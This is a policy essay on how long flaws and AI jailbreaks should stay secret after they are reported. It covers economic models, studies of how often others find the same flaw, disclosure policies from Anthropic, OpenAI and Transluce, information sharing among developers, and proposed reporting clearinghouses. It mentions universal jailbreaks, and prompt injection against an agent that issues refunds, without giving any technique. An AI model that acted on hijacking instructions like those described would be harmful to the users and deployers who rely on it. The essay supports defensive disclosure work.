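A software company pays to repair a flaw, but its users suffer much of the harm while they wait. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a coordinator such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the company decides when to release a patch. The paper finds that the company typically patches later than would be best for society, and that the coordinator can speed up the patch by shortening the secrecy period. It also finds that a longer period doesn't always lead to a better patch.

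As a hypothetical example, suppose that fixing a flaw in *t* days costs the developer 900/*t*, because a faster repair takes more staff. Each day of delay does 4 units of harm, of which the developer bears 1, perhaps in lost customers, and other people bear 3. The developer's total is 900/*t* + *t*, which is lowest at 30 days. The total for everyone is 900/*t* + 4*t*, which is lowest at 15 days. Finishing in 15 days instead of 30 would leave the developer 15 units worse off but spare other people 45 units of harm.

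Now suppose the finder announces a publication date. If the flaw is still unfixed by then, attackers learn of it and the daily harm rises to 16, of which the developer bears 4. The developer's cheapest response depends on the date:

| When the finder publishes | When the developer finishes the fix | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Only after a fix | Day 30 | 150 |
| Day 20 | Day 20 | 125 |
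| Day 15 | Day 15 | 120 |
| Day 7 | Day 15 | 216 |
| Immediately | Day 15 | 300 |

A 15-day deadline closes the gap, and a 20-day deadline closes most of it. A 90-day deadline would change nothing, because the developer would finish on day 30 anyway. A 7-day deadline is too short. Even with attackers at work, this developer won't spend enough to finish before day 15, so the deadline would leave users exposed for eight days and be worse overall than no deadline.

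The developer may bear a smaller share of the harm from a jailbreak, because most of it falls on outsiders. If the developer bore only 0.25 of the 4 units a day, it would take 60 days to fix the flaw. A strict deadline could be worse than waiting, because a developer that suffers little from the flaw may also suffer little from its publication. If it bore just 1 of the 16 units a day after publication, a 15-day deadline wouldn't get a fix before day 30, and the total cost would be 330, compared with 255 if the finder had waited for the fix. A 30-day deadline would bring the cost down to 150. Bad publicity or an angry government can increase the developer's share, as happened to Anthropic in June.

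The model fails if no fix exists. A deadline can't speed up an impossible repair, so publication would raise the daily harm from 4 to 16 indefinitely. Publication might still be worthwhile if people could protect themselves, for example by switching off a feature, and Arora and colleagues found that such workarounds can justify a shorter secret period. But potential victims of a biological attack have no such workaround. Most jailbreaks fall between fixable and unfixable, since the developer can block the reported technique but publication may help attackers find a variation that still works.

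### Whether publication speeds up repairs

The best-known test of the theory is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), in which Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, to compare how quickly companies released patches before and after a flaw became public. Once a flaw was public, a company that hadn't yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than makers of closed software.

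For example, suppose a company has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day. The chance that it has released one would reach 50% after about 69 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, that would take about 27 days.

This is fairly good evidence that companies respond to publication, but it doesn't show that publishing early reduces harm, because attackers can use the flaw during those 27 days. Finders also don't choose at random which flaws to publish. If they tend to publish the ones that are easy to repair, some of the apparent effect comes from that choice. The study is also about publication, whereas a deadline is meant to work as a threat that the finder rarely has to carry out.

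### How often someone else finds the same flaw

An embargo protects people only if attackers don't already know about the flaw. Two 2017 studies estimated how often a second person finds the same software flaw, and their results were very different.

For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on more than 200 working zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. The median share was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days. Over all 14 years, the share was 40%. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before the flaw became public.

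*Taking Stock*, a 2017 Harvard paper by Herr, Schneier and Morris, studied more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it independently. Overall, 12.7% were rediscovered, with rates ranging from about 3.5% for OpenSSL, which had only 57 records, to 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

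The Harvard figures are from a corrected version. The first, three months earlier, relied on duplicate labels in Chrome's records, but some of those labels marked repeat reports from the same person or from Google's own automatic testing tool. Removing these slightly lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox.

The studies probably differ partly because different groups of people were looking for flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who develop exploits privately look for different flaws, and use different methods, than people who report them. Many people who report browser bugs run automatic tools on the same code, so they are more likely to find the same bugs.

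The studies also missed different kinds of rediscovery. Herr and colleagues could count only those between the first report and the public patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw that everyone knows about. RAND could follow a flaw for years but saw only rediscoveries that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND's data therefore can't show how often a hostile state finds the same flaw and keeps quiet, which is mostly what critics of government secrecy want to know. RAND's collection of flaws was also small and may have been unusual.

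Neither rate transfers directly to jailbreaks. A jailbreak that combines a few public tricks seems more like an Android bug, because many people are trying the same tricks on the same few models. One that took a government team months of specialist work may be more like the exploits in the RAND study. A finder could therefore reasonably accept a longer embargo on a difficult jailbreak than on an easy one, provided the developer is working on a defence.

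Discoveries of the same flaw also come in clusters. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for about two years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other. A new AI model could make this more common by giving thousands of people the same bug-finding tool on the same day.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

This already seems to be happening in ordinary software. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, told other maintainers on a security mailing list that separate groups using AI were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a serious flaw in the PHP programming language, and another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one.

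In November 2026 Anthropic shortened the deadlines it sets when it reports flaws in other people's software. The changes, which it announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), apply to reports from 1 January 2027:

| Step | Old period | New period |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high-severity and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
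| Bringing in a coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Waiting after a patch before sharing full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic argues that the 90-day period assumed that people write fixes at human speed and that someone else is unlikely to find the same flaw, and that neither assumption still holds. It says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figures. It will agree on a different schedule when a flaw can't be fixed quickly, such as one in critical infrastructure or a technical standard. The new deadlines also don't cover findings by AI that no person has reviewed.

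In the sudo case, Todd Miller's patch arrived 69 days after Mirch's first message, so the new 30-day deadline would have expired more than five weeks before users had a fix. Anthropic would reply that it tries to supply a patch with each report, which might have saved Miller much of that time. But Anthropic also disclosed that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still not public, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. It doesn't explain the delay, but its experience suggests that deadlines will need many exceptions if maintainers can't keep up.

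OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws in other people's software, sets no strict timeline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but it may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer hasn't acted with appropriate diligence.

After a two-month effort to deal with the PHP flaws, OpenAI proposed a procedure for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz describes five stages:

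1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to protect others, such as hosting companies, get early access.
3. Responders tell governments.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is public, responders publish guidance and help people install it.

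Maintainers decide who gets early access, based on each organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. They would reconsider the schedule if the flaw leaked, if attackers started using it, or if a stalled repair increased the risk to users. OpenAI asked outsiders how long the whole period should last. This approach is more flexible than Anthropic's, but it puts less pressure on a slow maintainer and gives more people a chance to leak the flaw.

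### Objections from maintainers

Many maintainers of widely used software have little or no paid help. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced a programme to support them, acknowledges that they must sort through more reports in the same limited time. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises anyone who has just received a report to take a breath, because they have time to check it. A 30-day deadline makes that advice harder to follow.

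In the earlier example, an overstretched volunteer might face a repair cost of 3,600/*t* instead of 900/*t*. The best time for everyone would then be 30 days instead of 15, and a 15-day deadline would do more harm than no deadline. A good patch from the finder reduces this cost, so Anthropic's offer to supply one matters more than the exact number of days. The maintainer still has to check that the patch works and doesn't break anything else.

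Some maintainers would rather abandon embargoes on flaws found with AI. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects, wrote that processes built around a 90-day maximum were "bursting at the seams" (Stanley, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). He was tempted to assume that anyone could find such flaws and to stop handling them in secret. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied in May that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several internet address servers seemed to agree. Another participant recommended treating these flaws as already public, and Lang cited the duplicate reports in support.

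Working in the open would save maintainers effort and let more people help with repairs. But the duplicate reports show only that other researchers can find a flaw, not that attackers have found it, and publishing the flaw would spare attackers the work of finding it. Red Hat defends embargoes because publishing without a patch leaves users defenceless, and its employee Emily Fox argues that the speed of AI can't replace a process that depends on people and trust (Fox, *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, 2026).

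Two Linux flaws in 2026 show how an embargo can fail. According to Red Hat, the researchers behind Copy Fail told the kernel's developers but not the companies that distribute Linux. Somebody leaked details of the other flaw, Dirty Frag, which forced its finder to publish before anyone could develop patches. A 30-day deadline would not necessarily have made either failure less likely. When Johannes Segitz led a discussion among open-source developers on whether coordinated disclosure was dead, he admitted he had no solutions (Segitz, *Coordinated disclosure is dead. Is it?*, 2026).

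### Deadlines for others, secrecy for their own models

From January, a volunteer who receives a report of a critical flaw from Anthropic will normally have 30 days before publication. Someone who finds a biology jailbreak through Anthropic's bounty needs the company's consent to publish it, even after a fix. OpenAI reserves the right to publish a flaw in someone else's software if the maintainer is too slow, but a tester who has signed the non-disclosure agreement for its biology bounty can't simply publish their findings if OpenAI is too slow.

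An obvious objection is that the companies have this backwards, because they should be the best able to meet a short deadline. They have far more staff than most open-source projects, and they can change a closed model for every user at once, whereas sudo's maintainer had to wait for millions of machines to install his patch.

The best argument for keeping AI flaws secret is that publishing them brings fewer benefits than publishing software flaws. Software users have to know about a patch before they can install it, and a public description helps security teams check whether attackers have already broken in. A user of a hosted chatbot has nothing to install. Publication may also do more harm, because a filter that blocks one jailbreak can miss a close variation, other developers' models may still be exposed, and nobody can update the copies of an open-weight model. In biology, the potential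 harm is also too large to treat a mistake as a lesson for next time.

This is a good argument for keeping the working prompts and the model's dangerous answers secret for a long time, perhaps permanently. But the narrower confidentiality terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would protect both and still let a finder describe the work in general terms. That description could include the date of the report, the severity of the flaw and whether the fix survived retesting. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction for flaws in other people's software, holding back the full technical details for a time after a patch is available.

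The defence also doesn't remove the developer's incentive to delay. If outsiders bear most of the harm from a jailbreak, the developer has more reason than an ordinary software company to put off an expensive repair. A sensible rule would set one deadline for publishing the basic facts and a later one for the technique. Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme is a partial step in this direction. Finders can eventually publish, but they have to agree the timing with Anthropic, and no fixed date applies if they can't agree.

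### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to write one policy for very different findings. It divides them into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026). To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
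- Malicious people could use it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer first about some findings, including ordinary security bugs and a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally publishes these findings within 60 days if the system is publicly available. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also tell other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

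Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing findings about behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harmful responses to people with mental health problems. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

It makes economic sense to treat flaws that attackers can exploit differently from those they can't. If a chatbot encourages its users' delusions, attackers gain little from learning about it, and publication may reduce the harm by leading people to choose a safer product. Keeping the flaw secret for 60 days would then protect the developer's reputation more than its users. Publishing a jailbreak that helps with hacking, however, gives attackers a new tool.

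The third condition, that a fix is feasible, is harder to apply. Google doubts that anyone can fully fix jailbreaks, so a developer could argue that a universal jailbreak fails this condition. Yet Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability. If the condition is read literally, the most dangerous and least fixable jailbreaks would count as behavioural flaws, and developers of the affected models would have no general assurance of early notice. A clearer test would be whether early notice would let the developer reduce the danger, even with an imperfect filter.

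This ambiguity does less damage because Transluce makes an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, which it may withhold, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can patch. For the universal jailbreak that works on three closed models and one open-weight model, Transluce could warn all four developers, publish a general account after 60 days and keep the technique secret.

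Transluce may also skip the early warning for developers that offer no safe harbor or have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers better, but skipping the warning for a dangerous jailbreak would harm the public as well as the developer. Transluce also makes an exception to its 60-day limit for binding non-disclosure agreements, which it may have to sign to get special access. The limit is therefore weakest where the developer has the most control over the evaluation.

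Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Requirement 5.4 requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. As Transluce describes it, the requirement doesn't set a number of days, so other evaluators could presumably choose a different limit, though developers would at least know the terms before testing began.

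### Data that would settle the length of an embargo

Developers would first need to publish how long they take to block a reported jailbreak. The few known cases are encouraging but unusual. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one business day, and Anthropic announced its classifier for Fable within three weeks of reviewing the report. One case involved a government tester and the other a worldwide shutdown, so neither is a good guide to how quickly developers would act on a stranger's emailed report.

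Useful figures on repair times would include reports that a developer never resolved, because averaging only the successful repairs would make the developer look faster than it is. They would also distinguish the date a developer first added a filter from the date retesting showed that the filter worked. If developers blocked nine in ten serious jailbreaks within two weeks, a 30-day deadline would be reasonable, but if half took more than two months, the same deadline would mostly expose people to attacks that still work.

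Rediscovery is harder to measure because, as Google's staff found, it is difficult to say when two jailbreaks are the same. Researchers could agree on a definition in advance and have two teams attack the same model separately. If each team found 20 jailbreaks, 2 of them in common, a standard estimate of the total would be 20 × 20 ÷ 2, or 200. With 10 in common, it would be 40. These estimates would probably be too low, because both teams would tend to find the easy ones.

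With 2 matches, someone else would be fairly unlikely to find any particular jailbreak, so a longer embargo would carry less risk. But blocking that jailbreak would also achieve less, because attackers could find many others. With 10 matches, each repair would matter more and the embargo should be short. Ablon and Bogart describe a similar ambiguity in software, where a low rate of rediscovery may mean that flaws are very hard to find or that there are very many of them.

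The developer of a closed model could also search its records for earlier uses of a newly reported technique. This would reveal some of the secret rediscovery that the 2017 studies couldn't measure, although it would miss unfamiliar wordings and conversations the company had deleted. If such searches regularly found people using a technique before anyone reported it, long embargoes would be hard to justify.

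Developers and finders could test whether jailbreaks should stay secret after a fix by publishing a random half of low-risk ones as soon as the fix worked and the rest six months later. If working variations of those published early were no more common than variations of the rest, developers would have a much weaker case for keeping fixed jailbreaks secret indefinitely. The result might not hold for jailbreaks involving biology, where even a small increase in working variations could be too dangerous.

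## Whether developers will share findings with rivals and deployers

An embargo gives a developer time to block a jailbreak, but it does not help a second developer whose model has the same weakness unless someone tells that company too. Deployers, who build products on the model or host it, may also not learn of the jailbreak until publication. A finder can contact everyone affected, but few finders know who they all are. The developer that hears first has more staff and better contacts than the finder, but it also has commercial reasons not to share the finding.

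### A sharing game with two companies

Suppose two developers, A and B, each discover one jailbreak a month that also works on the other's model. A developer that tells the other about its jailbreak loses 1 unit, which covers staff time, some embarrassment and the risk of a leak. The company that receives the warning gains 3 units, because it can block the technique before anyone uses it.

| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
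|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | Each gains 2 | A loses 1, B gains 3 |
| **A keeps quiet** | A gains 3, B loses 1 | Neither gains anything |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it keeps quiet, and the same is true for B. If they play only once, neither shares, although each would be better off by 2 if both shared.

Real developers keep finding jailbreaks, so each can make its sharing depend on whether the other has shared before. Suppose each company shares until the other fails to, and then stops for good. A company that always shares gets 2 every month, while one that keeps quiet gets 3 in the first month and nothing afterwards. If a company values each month at a fraction *d* of the month before, steady sharing is worth 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + …, or 2/(1 − *d*). That is at least 3 when *d* is a third or more, and few companies value next month at less than a third of this one.

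The arrangement works only if each company can tell whether the other shared its findings. A doesn't know what B's staff have found, so when B reports nothing, A can't tell whether B found nothing or withheld a finding. If A detects withholding with probability *q*, B has reason to share only if it values next month at least 1/(1 + 2*q*) times as much as this one. That threshold is 50% when the chance of detection is one in two, and 83% when it is one in ten. If A never detects withholding, B has no reason to share, however patient it is. A company that expects to deal with the same rivals for ten years could meet even the 83% threshold, but one that might run out of money next year, or hopes to win the whole market, might not.

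The required fraction also depends on the payoffs. With perfect detection, it equals the sharer's cost divided by the recipient's benefit. If A expects to win customers when B's safeguards fail, warning B might cost it 2 instead of 1, which doubles the fraction to two-thirds. At a cost of 3, no amount of patience is enough. Sharing can also fail when one company finds more flaws than the other. If A finds three jailbreaks a month and B finds one, then at the original cost of 1 each, full sharing costs A 3 and brings it 3, so A has no net gain while B has a net gain of 8. The developer with the best testers may therefore have the least reason to share everything it finds.

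### Research on sharing security information

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary computer security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each spend money on security and can share part of what they learn. Sharing lets both reach a given level of security for less money, but each firm does better still if it breaks the agreement, cuts its own spending and relies on its partner's work. The economists concluded that firms need an added incentive to share.

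To keep the model simple, Gordon and colleagues assumed that a firm gains nothing when its rival is breached. They acknowledged that such a gain would be a reason not to share. The assumption seems doubtful for AI developers, because many customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June could have switched to a competitor's model the same day.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more hopeful. In their model, two competitors decide how much information to share and how much to invest in security, then set prices. Better security increases demand for both firms' products, and when one firm shares more, the other has reason to share more too. The benefits of sharing are greater for large firms and for firms whose products are close substitutes, which describes the leading AI developers fairly well.

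Protection against jailbreaks probably increases demand less than protection against prompt injection. Businesses will pay for an AI agent that strangers can't hijack, but jailbreaks mostly harm people other than the customer, and some customers would prefer weaker filters.

Sharing is also harder to sustain among many firms. If one of six companies withholds its findings, the other five can't punish it by ending the exchange without hurting one another. AI developers have no public rating of each firm's conduct. Such a rating can keep sufficiently patient firms cooperating, even if it is sometimes wrong, according to a game-theoretic model of this problem in *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016).

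### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs the main arrangement for sharing information between AI developers. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

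Members of the Frontier Model Forum may share three kinds of information: flaws, including jailbreaks; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model; and worrying capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what recipients may do with this information. For example, they can use a rival's jailbreak to improve their own filters or test their own models, but only for safety and security. This restriction should make companies more willing to share, because they have less reason to fear that a rival will use their reports to win customers.

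Some evidence suggests that members use the agreement. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their models' safety. But the Forum hasn't published how many findings members shared, how many members contributed or how quickly the others acted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much members use the channel, which it could do without revealing any jailbreak. The most useful figure would be the time between the first developer learning of a flaw and the last affected member hearing about it.

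Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. This fits the Forum's account if its members mostly exchange jailbreaks that their own staff found. Developers could share more of the reports they receive. Anthropic's terms, for example, let it use what its biology testers submit, so the non-disclosure agreement may stop a tester from warning a rival but leave Anthropic free to do so.

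Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Forum's agreement when Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards, but outsiders can't tell whether the report went through this channel.

The agreement also doesn't cover SpaceXAI, the Chinese developers or most deployers, because they aren't members of the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading developers. In November 2026 it also proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The scale would at least help members agree on which findings deserve an urgent warning.

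### Antitrust and other legal worries

Competition authorities tend to be suspicious when rivals exchange information, because doing so can help the rivals coordinate prices or limit output. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists concerns about antitrust law, privacy law, sales and share prices among the reasons firms keep security information to themselves.

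In testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked for guidance on when the public could obtain information that companies give the government (Meserole, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

A description of a jailbreak contains nothing about prices, so sharing it seems unlikely to harm competition. Joint decisions about how to respond could be more of a problem. If six developers agreed to delay their new models until all of them had a defence, customers might reasonably complain that the companies had agreed not to compete. A small developer that never got the warnings could also object that its larger rivals had given themselves an advantage. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, part of what firms gain from sharing comes from weaker price competition,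 which gives some reason for caution. The Forum says its procedures comply with antitrust law, and Meserole cited no case in which the law had stopped a company from sharing a jailbreak.

Export controls could apply if a report includes dangerous technical answers from a model, since giving these to a foreign engineer might count as exporting them. Developers could reduce the risk by leaving out the answers and describing only the technique used to get them.

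The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to legal reporting duties. This concern is reasonable for incidents but weaker for flaws, because telling a rival about a jailbreak that nobody has misused wouldn't normally start a reporting deadline.

### What deployers need to know

Deployers need to know which versions of the model are affected, whether the attack works through their own products, what an attacker could do and how to limit the damage until a fix arrives. They rarely need the jailbreak itself. If the flaw is a prompt injection, a shop whose chatbot only answers questions about deliveries can probably wait for the fix, but a company whose AI agent reads customers' emails and issues refunds may want to switch off refunds the day it learns of the flaw. Deployers also need notice of the fix, since a new filter can block requests that their products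 depend on.

Developers have some good reasons to delay sharing findings with deployers. When a developer can change a closed model for everyone at once, most deployers have nothing to install, and telling them early only increases the risk of a leak. An attacker can also become a deployer by opening a business account, so sending every customer a detailed notice would be close to publishing it.

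Developers may not know whom to tell, either. Longpre and Appel point out that companies often build models into products without the public knowing, which makes it hard to list everyone who might need a report. A finder's report may not help much, because most reporting forms record only the name of the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that people reach Claude through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products, such as Cursor. To repair a flaw, developers need to know which of these the finder used.

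Developers also have a commercial reason to delay warning customers. News of a serious flaw gives business customers a reason to try a competitor, so developers would rather announce the flaw and the fix together.

Developers could deal with most of this by giving deployers different levels of detail. A company that can add its own protection, such as a host that filters requests or a business with a powerful agent, should get technical details early and in confidence. Developers could send others a short notice of what to switch off, without describing the attack. For an open-weight model, the hosts should learn of the flaw at the same time as the developer, because they are the ones who can add filters.

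In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed its own rules, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Participants would have to disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). The draft sets deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also calls for confidential reports of near misses and for independent governance, so that no single company could control the findings (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026).

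A 72-hour limit would be a clear improvement for deployers. But SAFE is still a draft, and it concerns incidents and near misses, so a company that received a researcher's report of a jailbreak that no one had used might have nothing to disclose under it.

### Twelve ways to report the same flaw

If developers don't pass reports on, the finder has to send them to everyone. For their FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers. Seven of the systems show how much they vary:

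| System | Covers | Fields in the form | Accepts anonymous reports | Has a process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | OpenAI's systems | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI content form | OpenAI's systems | 12–15 | No | No |
| Google AI bounty | Google's systems | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic security form | Anthropic's systems | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
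| CISA | Any system | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE's AI incident form | Any system | 53 | No | Yes |

Of the 12 systems, 3 accept anonymous reports, 9 offer a route to publication and 8 have some process for coordinating with other organisations. A system counts towards the 8 if its operator has a way to share reports with, say, an affected supplier or a government, so the figure doesn't show that rivals such as Google and OpenAI tell each other about jailbreaks.

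Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about whether the finding is already public or about to be, although recipients told the researchers that they need this information to decide what to handle first. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that finders could spend a day or more filling in forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations.

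### Sending the four-model jailbreak through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is also the name of the free tool that Longpre and colleagues built to replace those separate forms with one. Suppose the researcher with the universal jailbreak uses it to report the three closed models and the open-weight one:

1. The tool asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it and whether it involves child abuse material. The researcher answers no, yes and no, and the tool treats the finding as a vulnerability.
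2. The researcher names all four models and describes the jailbreak. Only six fields are compulsory, but there are up to 30 for people who have more to tell.
3. The tool produces a report that both people and software can read. The researcher can download it without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.
4. The tool suggests recipients based on the answers: the four developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and databases of AI flaws. The researcher chooses among them and sends the report.

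This would solve the problem of repeated forms, but when the tool came out in July 2026, it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For now, the researcher would probably have to email some of the developers.

The researcher should also check the suggested recipients, because sending full details to the wrong one could expose a working jailbreak before anyone had blocked it. Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that would give databases only public information and developers the full details. Reporting to four developers at once also multiplies the legal risk, so safe harbor matters more, although the tool lets researchers leave out their contact details.

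The companies that host the open-weight model may still hear nothing. CERT/CC could pass the report on through its coordination system, which it plans to connect to FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who works at CERT/CC, expects the connection to let it issue CVE numbers and public notes for users, tool makers and companies that build on the models. But attackers can read a public note as soon as deployers can, so hosts that need time to add a filter would have to hear privately first.

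Finally, sending four copies doesn't set a common deadline. One developer might ask for 30 days, another might ask for 90, and a third might not reply. Somebody still has to choose a date and persuade the others to keep to it.

### Proposals for a clearinghouse

The 2025 plan by Longpre and his co-authors includes a Disclosure Coordination Center. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the center would pass each report to everyone who could help, including suppliers of training data, developers, hosts, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time. Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the researchers were talking to possible partners about a trial.

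Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse designed specifically for jailbreaks. It would have four jobs:

- **Intake.** It would accept reports all year from users and researchers, after checking who they are.
- **Grading.** It would judge severity by one published standard, with outside specialists to check whether a model's answers are really dangerous.
- **Notice.** It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share defences.
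- **Publication.** After the embargo it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers support, and release figures on how often each model's safeguards failed and how long repairs took.

The two plans would work better together. A system that routed reports without grading them would pass on many trivial or mistaken ones, and recipients might stop reading them. Longpre's centre would include deployers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan lists only developers and governments as recipients of notices, so it could leave businesses that build on the models waiting as they do now.

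Either body would also change the sharing game. If an outside finder reports a jailbreak to the clearinghouse, the clearinghouse warns the other developers, so no developer has to decide whether to warn a rival. The game would then apply only to jailbreaks that a developer's own staff found or that a finder reported to one company alone. The clearinghouse could help with those too by recording which members contribute, which would make it easier to notice the ones that don't.

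A group for sharing findings could reserve extra benefits, such as shared data for training filters, for companies that contribute. It shouldn't withhold warnings to punish members that don't, since that would mostly hurt outsiders.

### Theft, money and refusal to join

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it an obvious target for criminals and foreign spies. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in 2003 someone intercepted documents from CERT, a vulnerability disclosure coordinator, and posted details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. That January, a security company had also cut ties with CERT, complaining that it had passed the company's findings to third parties, including potential competitors.

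FLARE-AI avoids the risk of theft by not storing reports centrally. A clearinghouse that grades reports has to see the evidence, but it could keep very little of it. Suppose ten reports arrive each month, each with a working prompt. A thief would find about ten prompts if the clearinghouse deleted them after 30 days, compared with 360 if it had kept everything for three years, although developers would have blocked many of the older ones. The clearinghouse could leave long-term storage to the developers, who already hold the prompts and need them for retesting.

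The cost looks manageable. Rewarding twenty universal jailbreaks a year at $35,000 each, the top reward in Anthropic's biology programme, would cost $700,000, or about $117,000 for each of the Forum's six members. Secure systems and specialist graders would probably cost more than the rewards, but the Forum has already allocated over $10 million to research on AI security and evaluation, according to Meserole.

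Keeping the grader independent of the companies that pay it would be harder. Developers should pay a fixed annual fee, agreed in advance, so that none can cut its contribution after a bad grade. If each affected company instead paid a share of every reward, it would have a reason to deny that the jailbreak worked on its model.

Developers may also refuse to join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that FLARE-AI depends on companies choosing to engage with it. Joining first is unattractive because the clearinghouse would publish the first member's failures while its rivals could keep advertising their safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to promise to join a common severity scale if their competitors do, and a similar promise could work for a clearinghouse. A company that agreed to join once three rivals had done so would run little risk of being the only member.

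Meserole argues for building on existing channels, which he expects to be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. Finders already face too many places to report, which supports his argument. CERT/CC is a better starting point than the Forum's channel or Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse. It already accepts reports about any company's AI system, can keep finders anonymous and has coordinated a jailbreak disclosure across several developers. The Forum's channel doesn't take reports from the public, and it belongs to the companies whose failures a clearinghouse would grade. Gold Eagle is for flaws in ordinary software.

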